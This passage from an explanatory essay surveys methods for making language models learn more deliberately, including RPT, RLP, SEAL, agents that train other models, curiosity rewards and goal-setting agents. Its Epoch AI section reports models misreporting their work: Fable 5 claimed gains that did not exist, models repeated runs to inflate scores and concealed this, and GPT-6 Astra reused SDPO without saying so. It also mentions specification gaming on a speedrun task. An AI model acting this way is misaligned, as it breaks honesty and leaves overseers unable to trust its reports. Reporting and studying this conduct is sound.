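|---|---|---|---|
| Original, predicting at once | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Original, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Reasoning initially ruined the model's predictions, so a large part of the training must have gone into making its reasoning usable for this unusual task. The improvement over predicting immediately was three to four points. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the model's accuracy rose from 68.9 to 71.1 percent. Dong and colleagues also report that it beat a model more than twice its size, but the larger model had to answer without reasoning.

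RPT was much better for the model than ordinary next-token training on the same text. On a separate set of problems with checkable answers, the model scored 51.2 percent before either kind of training, 56.3 percent after RPT, and only 10.7 percent after next-token training. But the model could already reason, and nearly all the text was mathematical, so the experiment doesn't show what RPT would do for an ordinary pretrained model.

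### How RLP rewards a thought

RPT gives no credit for a thought that makes the right word more likely but not likely enough. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, measured how much each thought helped. If $x$ is the actual next token, $h$ the text before it and $c$ the thought, the reward is

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x \mid h, c) - \log \bar{p}_\phi(x \mid h).$$

The first term comes from the model after it has written the thought. The second comes from a comparison model that predicts without one. Suppose the text again says "the bacteria became resistant", and that "resistant" has a probability of 0.10 without a thought and 0.40 with one. The reward is

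$$\ln 0.40 - \ln 0.10 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

The model writes several thoughts at the same place in the text, usually 16, and training compares their rewards. With $G$ thoughts and an average reward of $\bar{r}$, each thought gets a score, called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar{r}).$$

Training makes thoughts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The table shows four made-up thoughts about the bacteria.

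| Thought | Probability of "resistant" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The infection came back, so some bacteria survived the drug. | 0.40 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| This chapter is about antibiotics. | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| An adjective probably comes next. | 0.10 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Antibiotics kill bacteria. | 0.05 | −0.69 | −1.39 |

The thought about the adjective did no harm, but training makes it less likely because the other thoughts helped more on average. If all four thoughts had made the prediction worse, training would have made the least harmful one more likely. Hatamizadeh and colleagues show that this still raises the expected reward.

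The comparison model is a copy of the network that changes slowly. After each training step, its weights become

$$\phi_{\text{new}} = 0.999\,\phi_{\text{old}} + 0.001\,\theta.$$

Hatamizadeh and colleagues give two reasons for this. If the copy never changed, the model would drift too far from it for the comparison to mean much. If the copy always matched the model, the difference could shrink towards zero and the model might learn to earn reward without thinking usefully.

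Under their formulas, however, the copy has no effect on the training step. The second term of the reward is the same for every thought at a given place, so subtracting the average removes it. The advantages in the table would be the same if "resistant" had started at 0.30. The reward of 1.39 means that thinking helped, but training uses only the differences between the thoughts' rewards, much as in Quiet-STaR.

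RLP also changes the weights only through the tokens of the thoughts. Training treats the reward as a fixed number, so it doesn't directly raise the probability of "resistant". If it did, RLP would partly be ordinary next-token training, and the model could improve by memorising the chapter instead of finding better thoughts. The predictions can still change indirectly, because the same weights produce both thoughts and predictions.

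### How much RLP helped

The table shows average percentage scores on mathematics and science tests. "Further training" means finetuning on worked solutions and then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Model | Ordinary pretraining | With RLP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| The same, after further training | 39.9 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron, 12 billion weights | 42.8 | 61.3 |
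| The same, after further training | 65.3 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 60.7 | 65.0 |

Nemotron's gain of more than 18 points shrank to about three after both versions had the same further training, so it is less impressive than it looks. RLP used only 250 million tokens of text, while the model had already seen nearly 20 trillion. On one broad exam, the model's score rose from 54 to 79 percent. It could hardly have learned that many new facts from so little text, so it probably learned to make better use of facts it already had.

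Thinking takes a lot of computing. Sixteen thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each can total more than 32,000 tokens for a single prediction, and the researchers rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document. Even so, the small Qwen model averaged 43.4 percent after RLP on 170 million tokens, compared with 38.0 percent after ordinary training on six billion tokens, which took about the same amount of computing. RLP also worked on ordinary web pages. But with thoughts of at most 64 tokens, the model did far worse than with no extra training.

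In their own comparison of RLP with RPT, Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that RLP scored 1.7 points higher when both methods used the same text and about seven points higher when both used the same amount of computing.

### Thinking about a text and learning from it

Of the five things an intentional learner does, RPT and RLP come closest to relating new material to prior knowledge. In a thought about surviving bacteria, the model applies prior knowledge to the sentence it is reading. Nobody tells the model which knowledge to use, and training favours whatever turns out to be relevant.

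However, a thought's relevance still depends on how well it predicts the text. In RLP, the average reward equals the amount by which the thought reduces prediction loss. If a misprint says that antibiotics don't work against bacteria, a thought that correctly explains why they don't work against viruses lowers the reward. RLP doesn't reward the model for rejecting a false claim.

Matching a text's next word is a poor measure of understanding, even when the text is accurate. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) points out that a text usually has many valid continuations, and rewards success on a task instead. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) keeps prediction as the goal but has the model reason about the whole next sentence. The model first needed finetuning to follow instructions.

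People learn more from a text when they explain it to themselves. RLP trains the model to have useful thoughts while reading, but does little to directly train it to remember the facts in the text.

While it reasons, the model works toward a purpose, which is to guess a word that someone else has already written. But it doesn't choose the text or where it stops to think, and it can't decide that it has understood enough.

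### Why rewards help after prediction

Rewarding a pretrained model for correct answers to mathematics or programming problems often improves it quickly. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) examines why, using a task simple enough to analyse. The model sees a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to give their product. This is called a parity task because the product depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd.

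A network can be trained to multiply a list of 1s and −1s using examples that give only the answer, or examples that show the running product after each number. For the list −1, 1, −1, −1, the running products are −1, −1, 1, −1, and the last is the answer. With 50 numbers, learning these steps is easy, but learning to answer in one step is extremely hard because changing any number reverses the answer.

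Researchers trained a network to predict the next token, and a quarter of its examples showed the steps. After about ten million examples, its answers were still no better than guesses, at least when it always wrote its most probable token. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers, and it learned to solve every problem with a tiny fraction as many examples.

The network had already learned the steps, but it used them only as often as its training examples did. Let $p$ be the share of its answers that show the steps. These are always right, while the short answers are right half the time. Among the correct answers, the share with steps is therefore

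$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the network trains only on its own correct answers, so the share of those that include the steps becomes the new $p$. Each round doubles the odds that an answer includes the steps, so a share of 0.25 grows to 0.40, then 0.57, then 0.73. Once the share passes one third, the network's most probable answer includes the steps. Even if only one answer in a hundred includes them at first, six rounds are enough to reach that point. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified network and found the same threshold in experiments with real ones.

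Like the orienting tasks in memory experiments, the reward gets the learner to use a kind of processing it can already do. If the network hasn't learned that processing, the reward has nothing to encourage. When networks were trained to multiply seven-digit numbers and only a tenth of the examples showed the working, they never learned the steps in pretraining, and reinforcement learning could not succeed.

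Tsilivis and colleagues finetuned a Llama model with three billion weights on school mathematics problems, with reasoning included in only 5 percent of the examples. When they then trained it with rewards, it quickly matched a model finetuned with reasoning in every example, then surpassed it with solutions unlike those in the finetuning data. They suspect that it was drawing on what it had learned in pretraining.

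### Old skills and new ones

Starting a model's answers with two particular tokens can sometimes produce most of the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the pretrained model Olmo-3-7B on a set of mathematics problems. It solved 42 percent of them, and 78 percent when they made each answer begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75 percent, and that training had made the same opening much more likely.

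In one stage of the model's training, 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "okay". Wang and colleagues repeated a shorter version of that stage, replacing every "okay" with "chicken". Answers that began with "Chicken" were then right 37 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent without the replacement. A student who says "okay" before a hard problem may have decided to think carefully, but the model's reasoning can depend on a learned association with a word, whether or not the problem calls for reasoning.

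But reinforcement learning can also produce methods that a pretrained model almost never uses. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested this in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* with a puzzle in which a network shortens strings of letters by fixed rules. They pretrained the network on single steps, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. Harder problems needed more single steps than the length limit allowed, so the network had to find shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step.

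The network first got better at single steps, and later found valid shortcuts and reused them on other problems. Before this training, it had solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

Training the network to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well, because a lucky attempt may contain invalid steps, which the network then copies. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in them than in successful ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar improvement in a language model with four billion weights that simplified logical circuits.

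These results are compatible, since even the new shortcuts combined steps from pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that a model doesn't always need much pretraining before rewards can improve it. After only four billion tokens, rewards raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from about 2 to 18 percent, although some runs this early failed. Rewards applied directly to the pretrained model also increased the share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts. When the researchers first finetuned the model on worked solutions, rewards reduced that share but made a single attempt more likely to succeed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that starting reinforcement learning too early brings limited gains in chess, and that a model's pretraining loss predicts how well it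 plays after reinforcement learning.

Rewarding correct answers fits Sutton's idea of a goal better than training on prediction does, and it can teach a network skills that nobody demonstrated. But people still choose the problems and how answers are scored. Abdulsalam and colleagues' network found shortcuts under a length limit that the researchers had set. The network may not have had the goal of getting better at the puzzle, and it could not have looked for easier problems to practise on, which some methods that reward curiosity allow.

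### A reward for being understood

Children use language to get things done, and other people's responses show them whether they have succeeded. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) tried to train a small language model with similar feedback. One model, the speaker, summarises a passage. Another, the listener, answers a question about the passage using only the summary. The speaker's reward depends on how closely the listener's answer matches the correct one. Only the speaker learns, so the two models can't develop a private code together.

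The researchers first checked that this reward could, in principle, teach grammar. The listener answered less accurately when they scrambled the words of a passage or deleted parts of it, so a speaker should benefit from writing complete, grammatical sentences.

In four attempts to train a speaker from scratch, alternating between prediction and the summary game, the reward never rose and the speaker ended up producing nonsense. A speaker that had already had extensive pretraining did learn to earn more reward, but mainly by saying more. Its summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70 percent. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for length:

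$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{length of summary}}{\text{length of passage}}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the listener's answer, and $\lambda$ sets how much brevity matters. With a large $\lambda$, the speaker dropped words such as "the" and "of", as in a telegram. A penalty for text that the listener found hard to predict changed the style much less. None of the versions improved the speaker's grammar.

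The training lasted only 240 steps, and the speaker did little better than chance on the grammar test before it began, so this is weak evidence against learning from communication in general. But similar attempts have also had little success with grammar. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on conversations between children and their caregivers, then rewarded it for replies that resembled a larger model's, or that a larger model rated highly or gave a high probability. Each of the four rewards they tried made the model slightly worse at telling a child's real reply from a random one of the same length. Training it directly on pairs of real and random replies raised its accuracy on this task from 64 to 68 percent, but did not improve its grammar.

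According to *Once Upon a Time* (2025), rewards from a teacher model made a small storytelling model better at keeping track of characters and objects, after it had written only a million words and received feedback on them. Most of its other language skills stayed the same. This makes sense because readers can often follow a story despite grammar mistakes, but they quickly get confused if the writer loses track of who has what.

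Being understood is closer to a child's purpose in speaking than predicting a word is, but Stöpler and colleagues' speaker has a very limited version of that purpose. It doesn't choose the passage, decide whether to believe it, or see the question its summary must answer. It also has only one turn, whereas a child who asks for juice and gets milk can try other words until the right cup arrives.

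## Can a model learn to write its own training updates?

A student who does badly in an exam may change how she takes notes. When a model studies a text by a method such as Active Reading, it writes notes and researchers train it on them, but its test results don't affect how it writes the next set. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system that adds this feedback by rewarding a model when it learns well from training data it wrote.

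### One passage, two loops

SEAL has an inner loop, in which the model learns from a text, and an outer loop, in which it gets better at writing material to learn from. Zweiger and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with seven billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a collection of short texts with questions and answers.

Suppose that one passage explains how some bacteria survive an antibiotic, and that it comes with five questions.

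1. The model reads the passage with a request to list its implications, and writes five different lists. Zweiger and colleagues call such a list a "self-edit". One list might repeat the passage in vaguer words, and another might spell out that the bacteria change and the patient's body does not.
2. For each list, the program makes a copy of the model and finetunes the copy on the passage and the list, with the ordinary next-token loss.
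3. Each copy answers the five questions without seeing the passage. Because chance affects the training, the program tries every list three times and averages the scores.
4. The program keeps the list with the best average and discards the other lists and all the copies.

It does this for 50 passages, then finetunes the original model to produce the winning list when given each passage. The updated model writes the lists for the next round of the outer loop.

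With $N$ passages and $M$ lists for each, the outer loop follows the gradient

$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij}\,\nabla \log p_\theta(s_{ij} \mid c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is a passage, $s_{ij}$ is one of its lists, and $r_{ij}$ is 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest. The losing lists drop out, which leaves next-token training on the winners. Zweiger and colleagues also tried more elaborate kinds of reinforcement learning but found them unstable.

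RLP rewards a thought for helping the model predict the text it is reading. SEAL's reward depends on what the model remembers once the text is gone, which is much closer to what a student wants from her notes. The reward also depends on what the model already knew. A list that helps one version of the model may be useless to a later one, so SEAL needs new lists in every round.

The outer loop throws away the copies that learned about the bacteria and keeps a better way of writing lists. To learn a new passage, the model writes a list this way, and the program finetunes the model on that list.

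### How much the model gained

After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly without seeing the passages.

| Training text | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passages only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passages and the model's lists, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
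| Passages and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passages and the model's lists, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The model's lists were at first much less useful than those of GPT-4.1, a far stronger OpenAI model, but they caught up in two rounds. The model's 0.7-point lead when it learned one passage at a time is too small to mean much. GPT-4.1 also had no practice at writing for this test.

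Much of the improvement may come from writing more. In an example from Zweiger and colleagues, the model's lists became far longer over the rounds. When they asked the original model for a "long list" instead of a list, accuracy rose to 49.3 percent without any outer loop, which was higher than after two rounds of rewards. Asking it to rewrite the passage in a few different ways raised accuracy to 49.4 percent. The outer loop still helped with these better prompts, raising accuracy to 55.6 percent for rewriting but only to 51.8 percent for the long list. Rewards evidently taught the model something besides length, but the prompt a person chose mattered about as much.

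Getting feedback on one list takes 30 to 45 seconds, because it requires finetuning a model and then questioning it, whereas checking the answer to a mathematics problem takes almost no time. A round needs 750 such trials (five lists for each of 50 passages, with three attempts per list), which take about six hours on two H100 graphics processors.

The model also forgets. Zweiger and colleagues updated it on a series of passages, retesting it on all the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell as the updates accumulated, though it didn't collapse. Training doesn't reward the model for preserving what it already knows, and the researchers suggest adding a penalty for doing worse on earlier tasks.

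### Choosing the settings for a puzzle

SEAL can also let a model make decisions about its training that engineers usually make. Zweiger and colleagues tested this with puzzles from ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, then applies it to a new grid. A small Llama model with a billion weights chose from a menu of training options. It decided whether to train on extra versions of the examples, such as rotated or resized ones, and whether the loss should count every token or only those in the answer. It also set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

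The model practised on 11 puzzles, trying 15 combinations of settings on each. It then proposed five combinations for each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 (72.5 percent) led to a correct solution, compared with 20 percent before the practice and zero when the model saw the examples only in its prompt. Training with settings chosen by people solved every puzzle, because the researchers had picked puzzles that such training could solve.

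The same human-chosen settings worked for all the puzzles, so the model could do well by learning one good combination, without working out what each puzzle required. The experiment shows that a model can learn from results to make an engineer's choices, but not that it can diagnose its own difficulty with a puzzle.

### Letting the model write the instructions

If asking for a "long list" helps so much, a model that could find such requests itself should have a large advantage. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a model search for them. In each round, Qwen3-8B proposed five templates, each with an instruction for what kind of study text to write and the settings for finetuning on it. The model then followed each template for 50 passages. The outer loop trained it both to propose the templates that had worked best and to write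 the best texts.

In one version, the model could also consult an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far. The archive started with templates that people had written for SEAL. The table gives accuracy on 200 passages outside the training set.

| Rounds completed | Human template, "implications" | Human template, "rewrite" | Model's own template | Model's own template, with archive |
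|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 26.3 | 46.9 | 27.9 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 36.5 |

Without the archive, the model barely improved. It settled on instructions to write metaphors (such as "X is like a gear in a machine"), conditional statements and paradoxes. Comparing photosynthesis to a factory might well help a student understand it better, but the comparison leaves out most of the facts needed to answer SQuAD questions.

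With the archive, the model first chose a learning rate so high that finetuning wrecked it. Similar failures from the same round then entered the archive as examples to avoid, and the next template was much better. This is a simple case of learning from a mistake in how to study. But the best template, which asked for paraphrases in several formats followed by a list of implications, mostly combined the two human templates at the top of the archive. The model never wrote a template good enough to replace either of them.

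Cheong and colleagues found that the model soon stopped exploring. If one template does slightly better than the others on many passages, it fills the data for the outer loop, and the model proposes it even more often next time. A similar process helped the network that learned to multiply 1s and −1s, where rewards kept doubling the odds of a useful kind of answer. Here it removed the variety the model needed to find better templates. By the last rounds, the five templates the model proposed with the archive had nearly identical wording and the same settings, partly because the prompt recommended staying close to settings that had worked.

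These results are weaker evidence about the idea than the table suggests. Each score for the model's own templates depends on a single template that it applied to all 200 passages, so one bad choice could ruin a round. The human "rewrite" template also did worse after each round, perhaps because the rewritten texts became shorter and left out facts. Cheong and colleagues changed several things about SEAL, including leaving the original passages out of the training data, and they reused finetuning settings meant for another model. Even so, the best result in the table came from a one-sentence human request before any outer-loop training.

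### An agent that trains other models

A more capable model can do more of an engineer's job. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a graphics processor and ten hours to improve a small pretrained model on one benchmark. They used four small models and seven benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, programming and health.

The agent followed workflows that the researchers had written from experience. After each training run, it had to test the new version, inspect 15 randomly chosen answers, and decide whether each main failure came from the data, the training, or the answer format. It then set an objective and a success criterion for the next run, looked for suitable data or wrote some, and recorded what it had done.

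The agent first improved the model on a set of health questions by training it on general medical conversations. It then looked at what the model still got wrong and wrote examples aimed at those weaknesses, such as advice for travellers and safety in several languages. When the researchers removed the evaluation workflow, the agent mostly left its data unchanged and retried training with different settings and random seeds.

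| Small models' training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without the workflows | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the workflows | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4, without the workflows | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4, with the workflows | 26.9 |
| Finetuning by the models' developers | 51.1 |

The workflows helped the weaker agent most. With GPT-5.4, they made one of the four small models slightly worse. Most attempts produced no improvement. In the runs that Yu and colleagues analysed in detail, the agent tested newly trained versions 111 times and kept seven improvements. The changes most often associated with progress included choosing data similar to the benchmark and correcting the format of prompts and answers. Some of the gains may therefore be specific to the benchmark, just as pupils who practise on past papers improve partly at that particular exam.

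The agent nearly passes the test suggested by Javed's question about the engineers on vacation, because it identifies what a model cannot do and prepares exercises without the engineers' help. But GPT-5.4's own weights never change, so it is acting as a tutor. People also chose the benchmark and told the agent how to diagnose failures.

### Inventing a better way to train

People had already invented the training methods used in all these systems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a new one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to improve on a strong existing method for further training a pretrained model. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a recent method developed by people that neither model had seen.

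In reinforcement learning, a model that writes a failing program usually gets a reward of zero, which doesn't show where the mistake was. Running the program often also produces an error message, which the reward leaves out. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes SDPO, a method that turns such messages into a much more detailed training signal without a stronger model as a teacher.

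On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent after accounting for the fact that the method slowed training and that part of its score came from repeated runs. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that it did.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives chance more opportunities to produce a good score. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's mean. Both models noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out.

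Newer models, whose training data probably included descriptions of SDPO, did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. So part of the models' difficulty was making an idea work, in addition to coming up with one.

This compares models with one human method on one task, and that method succeeded. Many human attempts to improve training fail, but nobody uses those for comparison. Models do better when a task has a clear measure of success and a trick can still improve the existing methods. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong forum post, Fable cut the record time for training a small image classifier from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds, although some of its other apparent speedups exploited the rules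 of the task.

Agents are also quickly getting better at carrying out research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of these tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. They seem to find it harder to come up with new ideas. In a study covered by Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, people chose broad themes, and 936 agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments. The agents' papers scored higher than human ones for rigour, but only 20 percent introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 percent of the human papers. Without human direction, the agents tended to work on small variations of existing benchmarks, much as Cheong and colleagues' model kept returning to the same few templates.

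### Who sets the test

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) counts a system as self-improving if it keeps improving without human involvement, even when it relies on outside tests or a teacher model. Learning with intention also requires the learner to hold the goal that the test measures.

SEAL's model learns to study for a particular kind of exam, like a student who has seen past papers but not the questions to come. SQuAD asks mostly for facts stated in the passage, and the model's lists came to break passages into simple, separate facts. If the questions had been about consequences several steps away, different lists would have been rewarded, and the model would have learned to write those instead. Active Reading stated a purpose in the prompt, with little effect. SEAL trains a purpose into the weights through the reward, and the model can't set it aside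 when someone needs the passage for another reason.

The test also determines what counts as knowledge. SEAL's grader compares each answer with one supplied with the passage and is instructed not to use outside knowledge. As with RLP, training therefore doesn't reward the model for disputing a false claim in the passage.

Zweiger and colleagues see SEAL's need for ready-made questions as a practical limit, since most texts have none. They suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is in its context, which would let SEAL learn from almost any text. But the model would then set part of its own test, and it could earn rewards by asking easy questions. The repeated runs in Epoch AI's test suggest that models will take such opportunities, so the model would need some way to tell which questions are worth answering.

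## Can a network choose what to learn?

A student revising for an exam can save time by skipping the questions she already knows how to answer. *Active learning* does something similar for a network. The training program has many examples without answers, and it asks a person to label only those the model is least sure about. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H(x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln p(y \mid x),$$

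where $x$ is an example and $y$ runs over its possible answers. Suppose a model sorts photographs of bacteria into two species. If it gives one species a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.20. At 0.6 the entropy is 0.67, and at 0.5 it reaches its maximum of 0.69, so the program sends that last photograph to a biologist. The learner who sorted circles by size asked about the middle of the uncertain range for the same reason.

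Dupoux and colleagues write that active learning can drastically reduce the number of examples a model needs, though that doesn't settle why language models need so much text. A model may also be unsure because the photograph is too blurred for anyone to identify, and then the biologist's time is wasted. One remedy is to train several models and look for photographs on which they disagree, using the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their entropies:

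$$H(\bar{p}) - \overline{H(p)}.$$

If two models both predict a probability of 0.5, the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions is zero. If one predicts 0.95 and the other 0.05, their average is still 0.5, but the difference is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49, which shows that the models disagree and at least one of them has something to learn.

People still collected the photographs, chose the two species and supplied the labels. An agent that can act, such as a robot or a program playing a video game, can find its own data, but it needs some basis for choosing where to go.

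### Curiosity and the noisy television

One such reason is a reward for surprise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward

$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big),$$

where $x_t$ is what the agent sees, $a_t$ is its action, and $\phi$ turns an image into a shorter description. This looks like the loss of a language model, but two parts of the system push it in opposite directions. One network learns to predict what will happen, which lowers the number. The network that chooses actions learns to raise it, so the agent tends to leave a place once its predictions there are good.

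Burda and colleagues tried this in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving the agent its score. One version collected more points than a randomly acting player in 75 percent of the Atari games. In some games, the curious agent did worse than random play. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated the longer the agent keeps the ball in play. Losing returns the agent to the intact wall, which it can already predict, so it learned to avoid losing. The researchers suspect this works because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next.

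Rewarding prediction error also fails when something will always be unpredictable. If a television shows static, watching it never makes the next image easier to predict, so the reward never runs out. Burda and colleagues' best descriptions $\phi$ mainly kept what the agent could affect, which should filter out some of this noise. But when they put a television in a maze and let the agent control it, the agent could produce surprises for itself without making any progress.

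The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate the problem. The screen in the last row shows random numbers between 0 and 1. The best prediction is always 0.5, which is wrong by 0.25 on average.

| What the agent could watch | Error now | Error after long practice | Error it can still remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corridor it knows well | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A door that follows a rule it hasn't learned | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
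| A screen of random numbers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that seeks the largest error will watch the screen. One that seeks error it can still remove will study the door.

### Rewarding progress

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first remedy that researchers proposed was to reward errors that fall over time. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested this in 1991. In its simplest form, the reward is the drop in error $e$ after one training step:

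$$r_t = e(\theta_t) - e(\theta_{t+1}).$$

This is *learning progress*. It is small for the corridor, where nothing remains to learn, and should be small for the screen too. But a single step is a poor measure of it. If a step moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the number that just appeared, the error on that number falls by a tenth, even though the next number will be just as hard to predict. Progress is easier to recognise over a longer period and on new examples.

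Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the agent's error on everything it has seen so far. Each later training step may raise or lower the error on an old observation, and when we add up these changes, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\big[e(\theta_t) - e(\theta_{t+1})\big] + \big[e(\theta_{t+1}) - e(\theta_{t+2})\big] + \dots = e(\theta_t) - e(\theta_{\text{final}}).$$

So the value of an observation is the current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training, which is the last column of the table. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. This is easier than the main network's task, because the critic only has to learn how predictable the door is, not what it will do. Setting the final error to zero gives the old reward for surprise, which is why that reward works only in a world without randomness.

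In a small grid world with both predictable and random cells, this agent learned a more accurate model in less time than agents rewarded for surprise or for visiting unfamiliar places. Bhaskara and Wang kept the world simple to isolate the effect of the reward. They did not compare the method with groups of disagreeing models, which also handle noise but take more computation to train.

### Agents that set their own goals

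A learner can get better at doing things as well as at predicting them. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan proposed rewarding progress in competence. This idea became central to research on "autotelic" agents, which set goals for themselves. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a description paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. The agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, and uses the function to score itself.

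In their view, an agent that practises the tasks it is improving at has a kind of learning goal as well as task goals, because it takes up a task to get better at it.

Oudeyer and colleagues have since tried this with a language model. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), they put a small model, with 248 million weights, in a text-based world where it could pick things up, grow plants and raise animals. They gave it 25,000 goals, of which 80 percent were impossible. For example, it could not grow a lion in a scene without the water needed for plants. Only about 25 of the achievable goals involved growing carnivores.

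To choose among them, the agent needs to know how good it is at each goal, and testing itself on all 25,000 would take far too long. So a second copy of the language model reads a goal and estimates the probability $C(g)$ that the agent will succeed. Training on the outcome of one goal also changes the estimates for goals with similar meanings. The agent's progress on goal $g$ is the change since an earlier version of the estimate:

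$$\text{progress}(g) = \big|\,C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)\,\big|.$$

The more progress the agent makes on a goal, the more often it practises that goal. The table shows this for four goals, again with made-up numbers.

| Goal | Success rate earlier | Success rate now | Progress | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the water | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0% |
| Grow a plant | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
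| Grow a herbivore | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 37.5% |
| Grow a lion without water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The agent has become worse at growing herbivores, and it goes back to practise because the formula counts a decline the same as an equal improvement. But zero progress can mean that a goal is easy, impossible or untried. The agent therefore chooses all its goals at random at first, and a fifth of them later.

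After 500,000 attempts, the agent succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in every category of possible goal. A second agent, which tracked its progress on each goal separately, never mastered the carnivore goals. The researchers told a third agent which goals belonged together and which were impossible, and it learned faster than the other two.

Here the learner's own record determines what it practises next, unlike in most language model training, and the practice changes its weights. It nearly passes the test suggested by Javed's question about the engineers on vacation. But it chooses from a list that people wrote, and a program written by people checks whether it has succeeded. In most of the systems Colas and colleagues surveyed, designers had also fixed in advance how the agent represents goals, how it measures success, or both.

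### The potion game

Gaven and colleagues wrote the rule for choosing goals into their agent. Large language models might have picked up from human text a sense of what is worth learning, and some automated research systems already rely on this. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the goals that models and people choose in a game about brewing potions.

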